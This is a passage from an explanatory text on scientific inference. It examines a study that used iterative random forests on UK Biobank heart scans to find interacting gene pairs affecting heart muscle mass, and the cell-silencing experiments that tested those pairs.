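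If researchers don't know even that much, they need a new experiment. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe an object circling a fixed centre. The pull could weaken with the square of the distance, like gravity, or grow in proportion to it, like a spring's. With suitable strengths and the right starting speed, both laws produce exactly the same circle, so researchers couldn't tell them apart even from an endless, perfectly accurate recording.

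An experimenter can instead release the object from rest at twice the distance. The spring-like force then pulls it inwards eight times as hard as gravity would. In Yuan and Liu's example, the two predicted distances soon differ by 0.138 units, while each measurement has a typical error of 0.1. Someone who picks the law whose prediction is closer to a single measurement will be wrong about 25% of the time. Averaging the measurements from 12 releases reduces that error rate to below 1%.

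## Heart muscle growth and a weak but useful predictor

Choosing an experiment to separate two possible laws, as for the object circling a fixed centre, is fairly easy. But a geneticist looking for genes that act together has billions of possible pairs and can test only a few. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) used a predictive model to choose pairs that might affect the growth of heart muscle, in *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*. The model was only about 55% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the researchers tested two of its suggested pairs in heart cells, they found evidence that the genes in each pair act together.

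### Effects that don't add up

A genetic variant is a place where people's DNA differs. In epistasis, the effect of one gene or variant depends on another. In yellow Labradors, for example, other genes override the ones for black or brown fur (Kay, 2026, *Epistasis, the sly genetic tag team behind some heart disease*). Most studies instead assume that the effects of variants simply add up.

Suppose people with neither of two variants have an average heart mass of 45 units, people with only variant A have 47, and people with only variant B have 46. If the effects add up, people with both should average 48. If they average 52 instead, the interaction accounts for the extra 4:

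$$I = m_{AB} - m_A - m_B + m_0 = 52 - 47 - 46 + 45 = 4.$$

Here $m_0$ is the average with neither variant, $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the averages with one, and $m_{AB}$ is the average with both.

Wang and colleagues studied the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body. Its muscular wall can thicken because of an inherited disease or a mix of genes and environment, and a thick wall raises the risk of heart failure and sudden death. The researchers estimated left ventricular mass, the weight of this muscle, from heart scans of 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. A neural network outlined the muscle in each slice of a scan. The researchers then added up the slices to get a volume, multiplied it by the density of muscle, and divided the result by the person's body surface area.

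The researchers chose this outcome after first trying to predict which people had a diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. None of their models beat 50% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people with and without a diagnosis. The PCS screening step rules out interpreting models that predict this poorly, so they did not interpret them. Tang, in *Towards reliable experimental recommendations of gene-gene interactions*, attributes the failure to the labels, because many people with the disease have never been diagnosed. A scan can measure the heart muscle whether or not a person has a diagnosis.

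### From 15 million variants to three pairs

The data covered about 15 million variants per person, which form more than 100 trillion pairs. Wang and colleagues cut the problem down in four steps:

1. They used two standard programs to test each variant separately for a link with heart mass. They took the top 1,000 from each program and merged the lists, which left 1,405 variants.
2. They compared only the people with the highest and lowest heart mass, and left out those in the middle. They did this three times, using the top and bottom 15%, 20% and 25% of men and of women.
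3. They trained a version of a random forest on 10,000 people to tell the two groups apart.
4. They grouped neighbouring variants into regions, named after the nearest genes, and ranked the regions and pairs of regions.

The grouping was necessary because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, which made the importance of any single variant very unstable.

To rank a pair of regions, the researchers scored each person by the share of trees that used at least one variant from each region to classify that person. They tested whether the scores differed between people with high and low heart mass. They kept a pair only if it appeared in more than half of 50 bootstrap samples and had a p-value below 0.1 at all three cut-offs.

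Three pairs remained, and all included the region around a little-studied gene called *CCDC141*. It was paired with *IGF1R*, which helps regulate the heart's development; *TTN*, a well-known heart muscle gene; and a region near *TNKS*.

Agreement across the three cut-offs is weaker evidence than three independent passes would be, because the tests share many of the same people. Everyone in the top 15% is also in the top 20% and the top 25%. A pair with no real link would pass all three tests about one time in 1,000 if they were independent, and one time in ten if they always gave the same result.

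The first step can also discard the interactions the researchers were looking for. Suppose 60% of people with only one of two variants have a high heart mass, compared with 40% of people with both or neither. If all four groups are equally large, 50% of people with variant A have a high mass, and so do 50% of those without it. The same is true of variant B. Testing the variants one at a time would show no effect, so neither would reach the forest. However, the top 1,000 lists included variants that missed the usual, very strict threshold for significance. None of the variants linked to *IGF1R* had passed that threshold.

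### How a forest finds a pair

A decision tree sorts people by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose there are 400 people, with 100 in each of these groups:

| | Without variant B | With variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Without variant A | 40% have high mass | 40% have high mass |
| With variant A | 40% have high mass | 80% have high mass |

The tree first splits on variant A, which separates a group where 40% of people have high mass from one where 60% do. Splitting the first group on variant B doesn't help. Splitting the second on B separates a subgroup where 40% have high mass from one where 80% do, so the path to the 80% subgroup uses both variants.

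A random forest contains hundreds of such trees, each trained on a different bootstrap sample with only a few randomly selected features available at each question. It often predicts better than a single tree, but nobody can read hundreds of trees and see which features interact.

*iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (Basu, Kumbier and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to find these combinations. The researchers train one forest, measure how useful each feature was, and train another in which useful features are more likely to be selected. After several rounds, the same features tend to appear near the top of many trees. A program then takes the set of features on one randomly chosen path and keeps only those that also appear on a second, a third and so on. If three paths use A, B and F, then A, B and C, then A, B and D, only A and B remain.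 The researchers repeat the procedure on bootstrap samples, and a combination's stability score is the share of samples in which it turns up.

In simulations, the iterative forests were generally about as accurate as ordinary ones. But in many settings they recovered rules involving up to eight features, while ordinary forests rarely recovered combinations of more than two. The accuracy scores would not have shown which was better for finding interactions.

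Basu and colleagues also tried the method on fruit fly embryos, using measurements of the proteins attached to DNA to predict which stretches help switch genes on. Twenty pairs of proteins had a stability score above 0.5, and other researchers had already reported physical interactions for 16 of them, which is the 80% that Yu and Kumbier cite in support of PCS. From the forest, Basu and colleagues also identified a possible combination of three proteins, Zelda, Giant and Krüppel. Fewer than 10% of the DNA stretches were active where Krüppel was scarce, compared with as many as 60% where it was plentiful and there was enough of the other two.

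The data included 23 of these proteins, which form 253 pairs. The 80% is encouraging, but biologists have studied these proteins for decades, so a fair comparison would also need the share of low-scoring pairs with known interactions. Basu and colleagues warn that the combinations they find may not be physical interactions.

A shared path also doesn't establish epistasis, because two variants can share one even if their effects are additive. Suppose 35% of people with neither variant A nor variant B have a high mass, 50% of people with one, and 65% of people with both. A tree that splits on A still benefits from splitting on B afterwards. Wang and colleagues added checks on whether a pair improved precision and whether the forest chose the two variants independently of each other. These checks make a purely additive pair less likely to pass, but a pair that passes is still only a candidate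 for epistasis.

### Is 55% a meaningful check?

The 55% figure is the balanced accuracy on 5,000 validation participants. It comes from the 2023 preprint, and Tang repeats it in slides that cite the 2025 journal article. The researchers set aside another 9,661 people as a test set but report no score for them in the preprint's main text.

In the first filtering step, Wang and colleagues chose the 1,405 variants using only the 15,000 training participants, so they avoided the mistake of the researcher who chose her coin-flip features before splitting her data. But they used the validation participants to decide how many variants to keep. They compared three list lengths, each with and without thinning out closely related variants, and chose the version with the highest validation accuracy, which makes that score slightly too high.

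By a rough calculation, this problem is small. With the 20% cut-off, about 2,000 of the 5,000 people fall into the high and low groups, so the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points. The best of six useless models would score about 51.4% on average. The forest scored 55%, more than four standard errors above guessing, so it very probably found some real signal. The researchers' minimum of 50% was much too lenient, since a useless model would exceed it about half the time. They also compared the forest with other methods, and it came first on almost every measure.

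The signal is tiny, however. If heart mass follows a bell curve, a genetic score that accounts for only about 0.8% of the variation between people can separate the top and bottom fifths with 55% accuracy. We would expect accuracy this low if these variants do affect the heart but diet, blood pressure, exercise and thousands of other variants matter too. At the first of the two invented hospitals, by contrast, the ward code was 95% accurate but did not cause anyone's disease.

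The accuracy check is much less informative about epistasis. It tests the whole forest, and a forest can reach 55% using only the separate effects of variants. The forest's lead over regressions that add effects is a hint that interactions helped, but that lead can't have been large, because the forest was only five points above guessing. The lead could also have come from a single variant whose second copy has a bigger effect than the first.

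### Silencing the genes

Wang and colleagues tested the pairs directly in heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. Some cells came from a 45-year-old woman with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy caused by a mutation in a different gene, *MYH7*, and others from an unaffected person. The researchers added short pieces of RNA that silence (reduce the activity of) chosen genes. Five treatments silenced *CCDC141*, *IGF1R* or *TTN* alone, or *CCDC141* together with one of the other two. The sixth was a control that used a scrambled RNA, which targets none of these genes, to show how cells respond to the procedure itself.

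After two days, the researchers pumped the cells through a narrow spiral channel, which sorted them by size, and photographed them with a high-speed camera. They measured about 13,000 to 52,000 cells for each treatment of each cell type. The table shows how much smaller the median cell diameter was than in the control.

| Silenced | Healthy cells | Diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| *CCDC141* | no effect | 3.2% |
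| *IGF1R* | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| *CCDC141* and *TTN* | 5.8% | 3.3% |

The best evidence for epistasis comes from the healthy cells. Silencing *CCDC141* alone did not change their median size, but silencing it along with *IGF1R* reduced it by 2.7 points more than silencing *IGF1R* alone. The reported errors are about half a point each. This result also doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Two effects can add up when cells are measured by diameter but not by volume, but a gene that has an effect only in combination is non-additive on either scale.

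The evidence from the diseased cells is less convincing. The separate reductions for *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* add up to exactly the 8.5% that the researchers measured when they silenced both, so the interaction at the median is zero. Silencing *TTN* as well as *CCDC141* reduced the median by only 0.1 points more than silencing *CCDC141* alone. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report strong statistical evidence of non-additive effects for both pairs in both cell types, with p-values below 0.0001. Their test used a regression on the batches in which silencing had worked best, and also looked at larger cells, where the joint effects were stronger. It could therefore detect an interaction missing from the medians in the table.

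Those p-values probably overstate the certainty. The cells came from only two to four batches per treatment, and cells in the same batch share preparation and conditions. Measuring thousands more cells from the same batches does not show how much the result would vary in a new batch. The silencing also worked better in some experiments than in others. If it suppressed *IGF1R* more strongly when the researchers silenced both genes, some of the extra 2.7 points could come from *IGF1R* alone.

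### Was the ranking any good?

Wang and colleagues tested only pairs that the model had ranked highly. They did not silence low-ranked or random pairs for comparison, so the results are better evidence about these genes than about the method that chose them. A useless ranking would produce two successes out of two 25% of the time if half of all pairs of heart genes would pass the same test, and 1% of the time if only a tenth would. Nobody knows the true fraction. *TTN* and *IGF1R* were also already known to affect cell size, so a biologist might have picked them without a model.

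According to Tang, the team showed two of its cardiologists a list of top-ranked genes and gene pairs, a list from the middle of the ranking, and a random list. The cardiologists preferred the top-ranked list, which suggests that the ranking finds plausible heart genes. But an expert who recognises *TTN* could choose that list without knowing anything about interactions.

Kay, writing for Stanford Medicine, reports that silencing any two of the three genes made the cells smaller. Those pairs would include *TTN* with *IGF1R*, which the model did not select and which could serve as a partial comparison, but only if the researchers checked whether the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. If silencing each gene shrinks cells, silencing both should shrink them further even without epistasis. A better test would silence perhaps 20 high-ranked and 20 low-ranked pairs, without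 telling the people measuring the cells which were which.

### Why the causal claim rests on the experiment

The UK Biobank data could have produced an apparent interaction between *CCDC141* and *TTN* without any epistasis, because the two genes are close together on the same chromosome. Suppose a third variant nearby, missing from the data, raises heart mass by itself. If it occurs mainly in people who carry both a certain *CCDC141* variant and a certain *TTN* variant, those people will have heavier hearts, while people with only one of the two will not. The forest would correctly learn that the combination predicts high heart mass, although neither variant affects it.

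Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap and found that no two of their selected variants had a squared correlation above 0.6, which still allows a correlation of up to 0.77. Overlap is a much less likely explanation for *CCDC141* and *IGF1R*, which are on different chromosomes, but differences in ancestry or environment could still produce a false link.

Better prediction would not show causality, since the combination would predict just as well in held-out people from the same population. But in the laboratory the researchers decided which genes to silence, so an inherited neighbour can't explain why one dish of cells differs from another. That evidence would be equally strong if the model had been 95% accurate or if the researchers had chosen the genes at random. Euan Ashley, who led the work with Bin Yu, told Kay that the only way to show causality was to "go into cells and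 actually manipulate those genes."

The team's heart tissue data provide weaker supporting evidence. The journal version of *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025) reports that the activity of these genes was strongly correlated in healthy human hearts and less so in failing ones. Genes' activity can be correlated because something else controls them both, and the weaker correlation in failing hearts could as easily be a result of heart failure as a cause.

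### From cells to people

The experiment shows that silencing these genes changes the size of cultured cells, but not that the variants in the UK Biobank make some people's hearts heavier than others', because inheriting a variant is different from silencing a gene. The two are reasonably close for *IGF1R*, since 82% of the variants in or closely linked to that region are associated with the gene's activity. For *CCDC141* the figure is only 14%, and 22% are associated with how cells process the RNA of another gene, *FKBP7*. Some of the region's influence on the heart may therefore come from *FKBP7*, which the experiment did not silence. In *TTN*, many of the variants within the gene's coding parts alter the protein itself, and reducing the gene's activity does not reproduce that change.

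The cells also spent only two days with the RNA in a dish, whereas a heart grows over decades under the pressure of the blood it pumps. The genetic results come only from White British participants. Wang and colleagues could not repeat the analysis elsewhere because no other large group had both heart scans and genetic data.

Some independent evidence suggests that the effect of *CCDC141* depends on other genes. In *Discovery and characterization of gene-by-environment and epistatic genetic effects*, Welz, Pierotti and colleagues (2026) disabled the fish version of the gene in embryos of four strains of medaka, a small Japanese fish. The embryos' hearts beat faster in two strains, but they detected no change in the other two. The difference between strains was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The researchers point out that this does not identify the other genes involved, and they measured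 heart rate rather than heart mass.

Their simulations also help explain why an interaction can matter for some people yet add little to a model's accuracy. Even a large joint effect explains little of the variation in a population if few people carry the right combination of variants. If 5% of people carry one variant, 5% carry another, and the two are inherited independently, only about 74 of the 29,661 UK Biobank participants would carry both. A model that predicted all 74 correctly would score barely higher than one that left out the interaction.

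To link the results in cells to the findings in people, researchers could edit the inherited variants into heart cells, first one at a time and then together. The changes in cell size would probably be much smaller than those from silencing the genes, and so harder to measure. But if the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects, that would be evidence that the variants interact, at least in heart cells.
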